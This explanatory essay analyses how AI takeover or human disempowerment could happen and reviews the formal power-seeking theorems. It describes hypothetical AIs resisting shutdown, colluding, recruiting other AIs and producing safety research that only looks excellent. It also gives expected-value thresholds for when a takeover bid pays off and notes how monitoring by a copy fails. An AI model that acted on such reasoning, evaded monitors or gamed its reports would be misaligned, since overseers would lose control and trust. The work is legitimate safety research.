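AI catastrophes need very different amounts of goal breadth, goal strength and capability, depending on how people lose power. One overwhelmingly capable AI might take power with almost no risk of failure, or a less capable AI might gamble on taking it. Many AIs with different goals might take it together. Or people might gradually hand it over to AIs that never sought it.

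### Capability as relative power

Whether an AI could take over depends on what everyone else could do to stop it, so the relevant capability is its power relative to all humans and all other AIs. A program that could have crippled the world's banks twenty years ago might achieve nothing against their current defences. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes AIs gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. For example, if an AI discovers new drugs and people own and control the results, its ability adds to human power.

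Grace doubts that being cleverer than any individual human would give an AI much power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to knowledge that others accumulated and to systems such as banking and the internet that help people coordinate. She also argues that great intelligence doesn't make a huge difference within one society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

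A person's power also depends on social position, such as whether they have a job, a vote or a high office. People might choose not to give AIs these things. Grace expects that owners will often keep the proceeds of their AIs' work, in which case a brilliant AI might earn its owners a fortune without gaining any power of its own.

However, Grace also guesses that AIs will be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power. Grace's argument is therefore strong when applied to a single AI slightly cleverer than the best human, but much weaker when applied to a hundred thousand copies working together.

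### Takeover by one overwhelmingly capable AI

An AI that is almost certain to succeed needs very little outcome breadth or strength, because the threshold rule then requires only a slight preference for power. If it could win in a week, caring about next month might be enough. Its goal still needs enough situational breadth to guide it in a situation unlike anything in its training.

Even an AI that wants only a high score for its current task could meet these conditions. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research calls this danger "outcome enforcement" in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). Humans could give the AI its score with very little effort, but they are unpredictable and might change their minds. Once the AI could easily overpower them, taking control might be the more reliable way to secure the score. Mallen somewhat doubts that such a modest goal would directly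 motivate the AI to take over the whole world, but he still considers the risk high at that level of capability.

This route therefore depends mostly on capability, and the AI would need to be far more powerful than all humans and rival AIs combined. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has criticised takeover scenarios in online posts, thinks this is unlikely. He observes that wealth among people, revenue among businesses and power among nations are usually spread out, and that a single holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. The comparison would be less reassuring if an AI could rapidly redesign itself to become more capable, since no person, business or nation has ever been able to do that.

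### A risky bid by a less capable AI

As success becomes less certain, an AI needs a broader and stronger goal to make a takeover attempt worthwhile. It gets the benefits of power only if the attempt succeeds, but either way it gives up what it could have gotten peacefully and acts against its inhibitions.

Take the earlier AI that values its best benign alternative at 100 and a failed takeover at 0. If it has no inhibitions, success must be worth more than 100/*p*, where *p* is its chance of success. If success is worth 1,000, inhibitions cost 50 and its goal has weight *k*, it will attempt takeover only if

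*k* × (1,000 × *p* − 100) > 50

| Chance of success | Value success must exceed if there are no inhibitions | Weight the goal must exceed if success is worth 1,000 and inhibitions cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 101 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 200 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 500 | 0.5 |
| 11% | 909 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | No weight is enough |

The middle column shows why outcome breadth matters. With a 99% chance of success, the AI needs to gain only about 1% from having power. With a 10% chance, power has to make it more than ten times as well off, which is usually impossible if its goal is satiable.

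The right-hand column shows why strength matters. As the chance of success falls, the AI expects to gain less, but its inhibitions stay just as strong, so the goal needs more weight to override them. At an 11% chance, the goal needs about forty times as much weight as at 50%.

A less capable AI would probably also need more time. It might have to gather resources in secret for months or years, so its goal would need a longer time horizon, and it would have to pursue that goal more consistently.

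A risky bid could attract even an AI with a modest goal if its alternative is poor or it overestimates its chances. Thornley and MacAskill's AI has a poor alternative because its developers would modify it or shut it down if it openly made paperclips. Overconfidence matters because an AI acts on its own estimate of its chances. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen notes that current AIs often confidently attempt projects too ambitious for them to complete reliably. An AI that wrongly believed it had a 90% chance of success would probably fail, but the attempt could still do great harm.

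### Could an AI do better by staying within the law?

Barnett argues that even an AI with a very broad goal might do better by gaining wealth lawfully than by fighting. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy a huge number of them. War wastes resources, can end in defeat, and would provoke resistance from everyone with something to lose, including AIs that care nothing for humans. Suppose an AI could lawfully acquire 60% of the world's resources, or fight a war that it had a 70% chance of winning but that would destroy a fifth of everything. The war would bring it 0.7 × 80% = 56% on average, so it would do better to stay peaceful.

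Barnett thinks this could remain true even if takeover were easy. Humans too weak to resist would also be too weak to pose much of a threat, so an AI would gain little by defeating them. He adds that AIs would have reason to respect the property of weaker parties, because newer models would eventually make them obsolete and they would then want the same protection.

The analogy with peace between people may not hold, though. *agi and war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the value of production now goes to people rather than to natural resources or machines, so an invader who kills the people destroys most of what could be gained. This would change if machines could do people's work. Trade hasn't always prevented conquest among humans either. European colonists in the Americas could often buy land very cheaply, but they still took much of it by force.

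Peace can also fail when both sides would prefer it. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war to AIs whose power is similar to humanity's. In this model, two sides can either divide some resources peacefully or fight for all of them at a cost. He identifies three reasons why AIs and humans might fail to reach or keep an agreement:

- **Disagreement about who would win.** Suppose war would cost each side 10% of the resources. The AIs think they have a 60% chance of winning, so they want at least 50%. The humans put the AIs' chance at 30%, so they will offer at most 40%. No division satisfies both sides. AI capabilities are hard to measure, which makes such disagreements likely.
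- **Shifts in power.** Suppose the AIs have a 20% chance of winning now and will have an 80% chance next year. If humans fight now, they can expect 70% after costs. If they wait, the AIs will demand at least 70% for themselves. A promise not to demand more later is hard to believe, so humans have a reason to attack first.
- **Missing focal points.** Human enemies sometimes agree to spare each other's cities and civilians. AIs might have neither, so there may be no obvious limit that both sides could respect.

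Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than humans, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows, and so has less reason to negotiate.

Barnett's argument also depends on the lawful alternative existing. An AI that can't own property or keep its earnings can't become rich by working, and Grace expects that AIs may receive no wages, which counts against him. Barnett suggests giving AIs legal rights, partly so that they have less reason to revolt. His argument therefore supports granting those rights more than it supports the prediction that AIs will be peaceful. But it does add a condition for the risky bid, which requires an AI with a broad, strong goal and no good lawful way to pursue it.

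### AIs that want reward

The AIs in these examples mostly want things that power could provide in large amounts, such as paperclips. But training might produce AIs that just want to do well in training. In a July 2026 article, OpenAI describes a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader, such as the system that scores it in training, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

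Mallen places reward-seekers in a wider family. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which he published in January 2026, describes three main types:

- **Reward-on-the-episode seekers** want a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- **Return-on-the-action seekers** want training to reinforce their current action as much as possible, and don't care about reinforcement for their other actions.
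- **Deployment influence-seekers** want to be the AI that does the work after training, even if they have to give up reward to achieve this.

These goals have great situational breadth because they can guide an AI in every task, but most have little outcome breadth. Mallen finds them plausible partly because they are simple and work well throughout training. An AI that sought reward only to gain power later would need an extra step of reasoning, which might fade away because training might never require it.

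The length of an episode determines how far ahead a reward-on-the-episode seeker looks. If it receives its reward after a short programming job, it has almost no time to take over first, but if it thinks its whole deployment is one long episode, takeover becomes a more realistic way to get a high reward. Developers could reduce the risk by dividing a huge task, such as advancing AI research, among many AIs with small assignments and separate rewards. Mallen notes that this would make the AIs worse at working together.

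A developer can often satisfy such goals easily by recording a high score. Even if the AI wants training to reinforce its behaviour, the developer could make the update to a copy and never use that copy. Mallen compares this to hunger. People who would steal to avoid starving are usually happy to obey the law when they have enough to eat, so a society is safer if they can get food honestly. Some similar-sounding goals are harder to satisfy, such as wanting influence over the version of itself that does a company's most important work, or wanting reward only as a means to long-term power.

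Mallen proposes that developers satisfy cheap preferences as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. They would first run honest experiments to find a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. They would then give it this payment after each task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. An AI with no other unintended goals should then attempt takeover only if

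chance of success > 0.99 × confidence that developers will pay

An AI that is 90% confident in the developers needs a chance of success above about 89%, while for one that is only 50% confident, a 50% chance is enough. The proposal resembles the plan to pay risk-averse AIs, but it uses preferences the AI already has instead of training it to be cautious about resources.

Finding out what an AI wants may be difficult. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charity donation and a high chance of whatever cheap thing it most wanted. Claude generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two conversations it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. Mallen is unsure how much to believe these answers, since an AI might hide a wish for reward because it expects people to disapprove.

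He also admits two limits that would remain even if developers correctly identified the AIs' easily satisfied preferences. The first is that if AIs become vastly more powerful than humanity, they may take control anyway, because they no longer need to rely on humans to keep satisfying those preferences.

The second concerns breadth. Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences may leave more ambitious ones to control its behavior. Mallen gives a simplified example of an AI whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% dangerously ambitious. Once the first part is satisfied, the ambitious part could direct nearly everything the AI does, although the AI would still care about losing what satisfies the first part. New ambitions might also develop while the AI is in use. One copy might adopt a long-term goal during a difficult project, then spread it to other copies through shared notes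 or messages.

Reward-seeking could contribute to a catastrophe without any attempt at takeover. Mallen worries that reward-seeking AIs assigned to safety research would produce work that looks excellent in every way people can check but is otherwise poor. Developers might then build a much more dangerous AI because they trusted this research.

### Joint action by many AIs with different goals

Many narrow goals can add up to a broad effect if human control is an obstacle to all of them. Suppose one AI wants to keep running a port, another wants to keep running a power grid, and a thousand more each want to keep some other job. If people plan to replace them all, the AIs share a reason to prevent it. Together they might take over most of what people depend on, even though none of them cares about the whole world.

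Sharing the gains makes a joint takeover less attractive to each AI. Suppose each AI can get 1% of the world's resources peacefully, values resources in proportion to their amount, and would end up with nothing if a takeover failed. An AI acting alone would try if its chance of success were above 1%. In a group of ten that shared everything equally, each would want a chance above 10%. In a group of a hundred, even certain victory would give each AI only the 1% it could get peacefully.

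But a larger group is also more powerful. If one AI has a 0.01% chance of success alone and ten together have a 30% chance, each member of the group can expect 3% of the world's resources, so joining is worthwhile. Joint action makes sense when the chance of success grows faster than the number of AIs sharing the gains. Barnett points out that recruiting allies also risks exposure. If each of twenty recruits independently had a 5% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that none of them did would be about 36%.

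Goals that take few resources to satisfy change this calculation, because an AI that wants only a high score loses nothing if another AI takes the rest of the universe. Mallen suggests that one ambitious AI could recruit many unambitious ones by promising them reward after a takeover. The promise would be believable if the AIs looked capable of winning, because keeping it would take almost no resources. Only one member of the group would then need a broad goal. The others would be harder to recruit if their goals had already been satisfied.

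Selfishness also makes these AIs unreliable allies for one another. A reward-seeker would report another reward-seeker if this earned it a higher reward, so developers could use one copy of a model to monitor another. This could stop working if the AIs learned to plan attacks that humans couldn't recognise even after careful inspection, because the monitor would no longer expect a reward for reporting them.

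AIs might not need a government to act together. Goldstein describes how they might begin with strikes at companies that employ them, then pool money for research, and eventually set up their own police forces and taxes. Less organised groups might wage a guerrilla war. Barnett thinks a future war is more likely to have both AIs and humans on each side. He would call this a really bad war rather than an AI takeover.

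Each AI in a group could have modest capability, but the group would need enough power to defeat the humans and any AIs on their side, including the ability to coordinate undetected. The members would also need goals strong and consistent enough to keep them from abandoning the plan or betraying one another.

### Gradual loss of human control

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army, and those people can refuse orders. If AIs did most of this work, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed.

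Competition could cause this even if many people disliked it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose business to one that let AIs decide, and a country that relied on human soldiers might fear one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift could continue even while each AI followed the local specification of its goals. An AI that runs a warehouse, for example, would not need goals about anything outside the warehouse.

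Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people might live comfortably on investments or government payments while having less and less say over the economy and the state. If it is absolute, they might struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies had bid up the price of land and energy. Government payments could prevent poverty but would make people more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens.

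*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AIs. It lists the competence of these AIs as variable. A single system may be very limited, but the version by Kulveit and colleagues requires AIs that can together replace people in most important work.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance that would slow it down, such as political movements or conflict. People also respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI might similarly cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

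Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken. Companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and a government could use AI surveillance to help stop protests before they grew. Jedlička's objection is strongest early on, when workers can still strike and the state still needs their taxes. If people waited until AIs had replaced them in most jobs, they would have much less power to resist.

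Another objection is that the power might go to the humans who own the AIs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen but argue that the owners might lose control too. AIs could work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for anyone to supervise them closely. The owners might formally keep their authority while relying on AIs for nearly every decision.

Gradual disempowerment also complicates Barnett's defence of lawful gain. He does not think a peaceful transfer of most wealth to AIs would be very bad in itself, partly because he expects many AIs to be sentient and thinks their interests could matter as much as ours. He also expects humans to live well from their investments and legal privileges, much as retired people do now. But those privileges would depend on institutions that relied less and less on human support. An AI that obeyed every law could still help to disempower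 people, especially if AI companies influenced the laws.

The table gives the least that each route seems to require.

| Route | Breadth | Strength | Capability relative to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one overwhelmingly capable AI | A goal that extends past the takeover and benefits at least slightly from it | Enough to act on a small gain | Far more power than all humans and other AIs combined |
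| Risky bid by a less capable AI | A goal that power would serve much better than peaceful options would, or a modest goal that people are about to frustrate | Enough to outweigh inhibitions and keep to a long plan | A realistic chance of success, or a mistaken belief in one |
| Joint action by many AIs | Narrow goals that human control obstructs, or one broad goal and many that are cheap to satisfy | Enough for members to keep cooperating | Modest for each AI, but enough as a group to defeat its opponents |
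| Gradual loss of human control | No more than the assigned tasks require | Enough to do the work well | Collectively able to replace people in most important work, with no single AI dominant |

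## What do the power-seeking theorems assume about each?

Instrumental convergence began as an informal argument, and since 2016 several researchers have tried to prove versions of it. Their theorems concern simplified agents in simplified worlds. Each theorem depends on assumptions about how broad the agent's goals are, how strongly it pursues them and what it can do. Some of these assumptions are easy to miss because they are part of a definition or depend on a single parameter.

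### Counting goals in a world with three outcomes

The best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward.

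Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in a library or a garden. A reward function can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways.

| Off | Library | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

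Staying on is best in four of the six cases, and this holds for any three different numbers. To see why, take any reward function that favours shutting down. Swapping the rewards for "off" and "library" gives one that favours staying on, and so does swapping "off" and "garden". No two of these swaps produce the same reward function, so at least two reward functions favour staying on for each one that favours shutting down.

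Turner and colleagues call a set of reshuffled reward functions like this an orbit. Their claim that "most" reward functions favour an action means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. It doesn't mean that most goals developers are likely to give an AI would favour it.

They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

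Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V\*(*s*) − R(*s*))

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off. While it can still choose between the library and the garden, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

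Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for an agent that wants an outcome it can reach by going north-east.

### How patience and indifference affect the count

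The discount factor γ determines the goal's breadth in time. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ^*t* of its value, so an agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next step, and one with γ near 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

Suppose being off is worth 0.6 to the robot at every step, starting with the next one. If it stays on, it spends the next step in a corridor worth 0, then gets 1 at every step in the library. Measured from the next step, shutting down is worth 0.6 / (1 − γ) and going to the library is worth γ / (1 − γ), so the robot stays on only if γ is above 0.6. When γ is 0.5, shutting down is worth 1.2 and going to the library is worth 1. When γ is 0.9, the values are 6 and 9.

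Some of the results hold for every discount factor γ, but only if the possible futures after one action contain an exact step-for-step copy of those after another. The result about shutdown applies to many more environments, but it concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues proved that power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but left open how far their conclusions about optimal behaviour extend to agents that are very patient but still discount future reward.

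The count also depends on the goal distinguishing between the outcomes. Suppose the robot cares only about a chess game that has already ended, so being off, in the library or in the garden is worth the same to it. Reshuffling three equal values always produces a tie. The theorem still holds, because "at least as many" allows zero on both sides, but the robot has no reason to stay on.

A goal that is easy to satisfy also produces many ties. If two of the three outcomes are worth 10 and the other is worth 0, there are three ways to assign those values, and in two of them shutting down is as good as anything else the robot could do.

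Narrow goals like these almost never occur if researchers draw the reward for each state independently from a continuous range, as in the calculation of power above. The chance that two states get equal rewards is then zero, so a randomly chosen agent cares at least slightly about every difference between states. By contrast, a chess program that cares about one game is indifferent between almost all the ways the rest of the world could be. Drawing rewards this way therefore gives the agents great outcome breadth.

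### What an optimal policy takes for granted

An optimal agent pursues its goal at full strength, without getting distracted or giving up. Its reward function contains everything it cares about. Because rewards depend on states rather than actions, an aversion to lying can affect the agent only if the model includes a separate state for having lied.

The count also ignores how much better the best option is. Suppose the library is worth 10, being off is worth 9.99 and the garden is worth 0. The table counts this as a goal that favours staying on. But if resisting shutdown carried a 1% risk of ending up in the garden, staying on would be worth only 9.9, and the robot would do better to shut down. Applied to the threshold rule for takeover, the theorem addresses whether success would be better than the peaceful alternative, but not whether it would be better by enough to justify a risk or outweigh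 an inhibition.

Optimality also assumes full competence. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy by which the reader picks a winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent can go left, where it has two outcomes, or right, where it has three. Two on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that hasn't discovered those actions can reach only one outcome there, so it has more power on the left.

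Turner and colleagues give a second definition of power for such limited agents, based on the policies the agents know, but their main theorems use optimal policies. They acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, that agents cannot observe everything in most real tasks, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligence will seek power.

### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the count also holds for agents that aren't optimal, as long as their way of making decisions is retargetable. A way of making decisions is retargetable from shutting down to staying on if, whenever some goal makes the agent shut down, a reshuffled version of that goal would make it stay on. If every such goal has *n* of these reshufflings, and they never produce the same goal, then in each orbit at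 least *n* times as many goals lead to staying on as to shutting down. With 500 outcomes available after staying on and one after shutting down, the ratio for an optimal agent is at least 500 to 1.

Many kinds of agent meet this condition. One is a satisficer that picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3. It always stays on in the two rows of the table where being off is worth 0. In the other four, being off and one other outcome are both good enough, so it stays on half the time. It is therefore never more likely to shut down than to stay on. An agent that tries to get the *lowest* reward stays on in four of the six rows, as does one that tries to get the highest.

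Even an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random stays on two thirds of the time. Without the assumption of optimality, the argument therefore requires almost nothing about goal strength, but it still requires capability, because the agent must be able to bring about whichever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference between picking outcomes at random and picking actions at random to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning a steering wheel at random.

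The result also covers quantilizers, but only if their base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. A quantilizer with that base distribution loses the protection of starting from fairly safe plans.

The conclusion can reverse depending on whether the agent chooses between outcomes or between actions. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of deadly traps, begins with five possible actions. Suppose that climbing down a ladder is the only one that keeps the player alive. An agent that rates the actions themselves, regardless of what follows, would choose one of the four fatal actions for most goals. An agent that rates final outcomes would usually climb down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. The theorem predicts survival only for agents that care about consequences and can foresee them.

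Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to get out of the game's first room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. A method that can explore further might stay in the room when keys are worth more than swords, and leave to find a sword when the values are swapped. They speculate that, for most reward settings, sufficiently capable methods will train agents that seek power in the real world. This argument depends largely on capability, because a system that cannot find the outcomes that require power will not pursue them, however much they would serve its goal.

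### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't pick goals out of an orbit at random, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end of the level in their game, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would count.

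The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it can't return from there to any state it visited in training. Since training gave no information about the rewards for these new states, reshuffling those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent is patient enough, and carrying on lets it reach *n* states that it could keep returning to, then at least *n* / (*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

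A state counts towards *n* only if the agent is patient enough that the expected number of visits to it, discounted for time, is greater than one. If the agent takes 50 steps to reach a state and can then stay there forever, this number is γ^49 / (1 − γ), where a higher γ means a more patient agent. With γ at 0.9 the number is only about 0.06, so the state does not count. With γ at 0.99 it is about 61, so the state does. More distant states can therefore count when the agent is more patient.

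In the model, the agent also receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the rewards for other states repeatedly. With γ at 0.95, a library that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth 20 in total. An agent that valued being off at 10 would therefore stay on, even though it values shutdown ten times as much as one step in the library. Turner and colleagues made shutdown give its reward at every step for ever, which is more favourable to agents that like being off.

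The most doubtful assumption concerns situational breadth. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent carries a goal into the new situation and pursues it optimally there, but that training has no influence on which new states the goal favours. Real training seems to have some influence. After being trained to follow instructions in English, InstructGPT also followed them in French, although many other responses to French would have fitted its English training just as well. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of a goal among the simplifications they want later work to examine.

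### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and each region's share determines what the agent can do there. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it always carries out the best strategy available.

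Suppose the agent wants to make paperclips in a factory and doesn't care what happens in a nearby field. Covering the field with solar panels would use 10 units of energy and return 30. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan like this, which returns all the resources it uses and produces new ones. They prove that if the agent can carry out the plan with energy it isn't using elsewhere, adding the plan never lowers its utility. This is because the factory can run exactly as before, and what happens to the field doesn't affect the agent's utility.

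The agent also needs a use for the extra energy, or it has no reason to take the field. If the factory can use only 10 units, the agent is indifferent to whether it takes the field. If more energy always means more paperclips, it takes the field. The argument therefore applies only to goals that extra resources would serve, though those goals need not mention where the resources come from.

The model also leaves out some ordinary reasons for restraint. The agent's utility depends only on how the regions end up, so it has no objection to theft or violence as such. What happens in each region depends only on that region's state and on what the agent does there, so the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. People in the field could make the panels harder to install, but they couldn't go to the factory and break the machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that such independence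 is not entirely realistic. They allow for trade, and conclude that the agent will trade only while it gains more that way than by taking resources by force or other means.

### Ranking options by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume less about the agent's goals and surroundings. He represents the agent's situation as a tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy for the whole tree gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

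Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, but its utility function is random. The random process favours no outcome over another in advance, rules out no range of utility functions, and has no chance of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He compares four ways option A could give such an agent more power than option B.

| Why A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
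|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A would offer every lottery that B offers, and more, if some outcomes swapped labels | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| A would extend B's range in every direction if some outcomes swapped labels | Is more likely to choose A |

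The proofs for the top two rows are simple. If A offers everything that B does, the agent can never do worse with A. For any lottery that only A offers, some utility functions rank it above everything in B. Since the random process doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, the agent has some chance of strictly preferring A and no chance of strictly preferring B.

A extends B's range in every direction if, for example, B gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3 and A lets the agent raise any one of them to 40%, lowering the other two to 30%. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another does better with A.

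Such an agent would also accept some risk to get A. If it values only one of the three outcomes, it would accept up to a 17% chance of getting the worst outcome instead. If two outcomes are equally good and only the third is bad, it would accept a chance of less than 5%. Both agents want more power, but the first would accept much more risk to get it.

Swapping labels lets us compare options that lead to different outcomes, but the conclusion is weaker. Tarsney gives the example of an agent that can go up, for a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries, which both keep outcome 3 at 1/6 but make outcome 1 less likely and outcome 2 more likely. Going down offers more choice, but the agent is equally likely to go either way, because its decision depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome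 2.

He also proved that no ranking of options by power can predict a random agent's choices in every case. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the best expected utility that two very different agents can get from each of these options and from two much more powerful ones.

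| Option | Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome | 1 | 0.11 |
| Make any one outcome three times as likely as each other outcome | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Bring about any outcome with certainty | 1 | 1 |
| Bring about any outcome with 99% probability, with a 1% risk of the worst | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers to make its favourite outcome more likely. An observer who doesn't know which kind is more common can't predict which option a random agent will choose, so neither option is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour.

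### When capability can replace knowledge of goals

This problem doesn't arise with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better for either agent, so an observer needs to know much less about an agent's goals to predict its choice when absolute power is available. Real agents will never have quite this much power, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky.

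Knowing an agent's capability can therefore replace some knowledge of its goals, as in Carlsmith's account of an AI that could take over very easily. But an observer can't tell from capability how content the agent would be without power. The easy-to-please agent gets 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and only 0.99 from near-absolute power, so it declines the greater power. Tarsney makes a similar exception for agents whose prospects are already very good or who would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek power. An observer still needs to know whether the goal is satiable and what the agent would sacrifice for it.

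The assumptions behind the main results differ most on strength.

| Result | Breadth | Strength | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, on shutdown | The goal distinguishes between lasting outcomes and has no time limit | Optimal pursuit of everything the agent values | Knows its world and finds the best policy |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Reshuffling the goal can change which outcomes the agent picks | Almost any, and even random choice will do | Can bring about the outcomes it picks |
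| Krakovna and Kramar | The goal applies in new situations and looks far enough ahead | Optimal pursuit | Still finds the best policy outside training |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The goal benefits from more resources somewhere | The best strategy, with no objection to any means | Can carry out that strategy without retaliation from other regions |
| Tarsney | The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes | Maximises expected utility | Knows its options, with the clearest predictions near absolute power |

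### Is it trivial that power is useful?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. In a passage Tarsney quotes, Gallow objects that some definitions of power make the instrumental convergence thesis true but uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful.

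Tarsney replies that a simple result can still be informative. His theorems imply that agents will accept some risk to gain power, and they also support more specific claims. An AI that stays on can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, so it has at least as many lotteries to choose from as it would if it were shut down. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. But he concedes that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. The theorems are safest to apply when an agent can gain power without giving anything up, which an AI trying to take power from people usually can't do.

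Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports a further argument of Gallow's. Even if superintelligent agents tend to preserve their options, disempowering people might not preserve them, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. This is more convincing about killing people than about controlling them, because an AI could later give up control but could not bring back the people it had killed. According to Thorstad, Gallow concludes more broadly that nobody can show that AIs will seek power in a troubling way without assuming something substantial about what they want.

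### Thorstad's objections to counting

Thorstad argues that the theorem by Turner and colleagues supports the wrong premise. The case for catastrophe requires that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them. A tendency to avoid shutdown mainly helps with the later question of why people couldn't simply switch such an AI off. An agent could also seek power, in the sense of being better placed to achieve its goals, for a harmless purpose such as saving the whales.

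The objection is right about what the theorem proves. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Still, resistance to shutdown would matter even in an AI with fairly harmless goals, because it would take away a way to correct mistakes.

Thorstad also uses an example called Dreamland to show how much the counting argument's result depends on the way a model divides up outcomes. The example replaces the robot's single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep. The robot can move freely between these states but can never leave them. If Dreamland has 20 lasting states and staying out of it leads to only two, the counting argument implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

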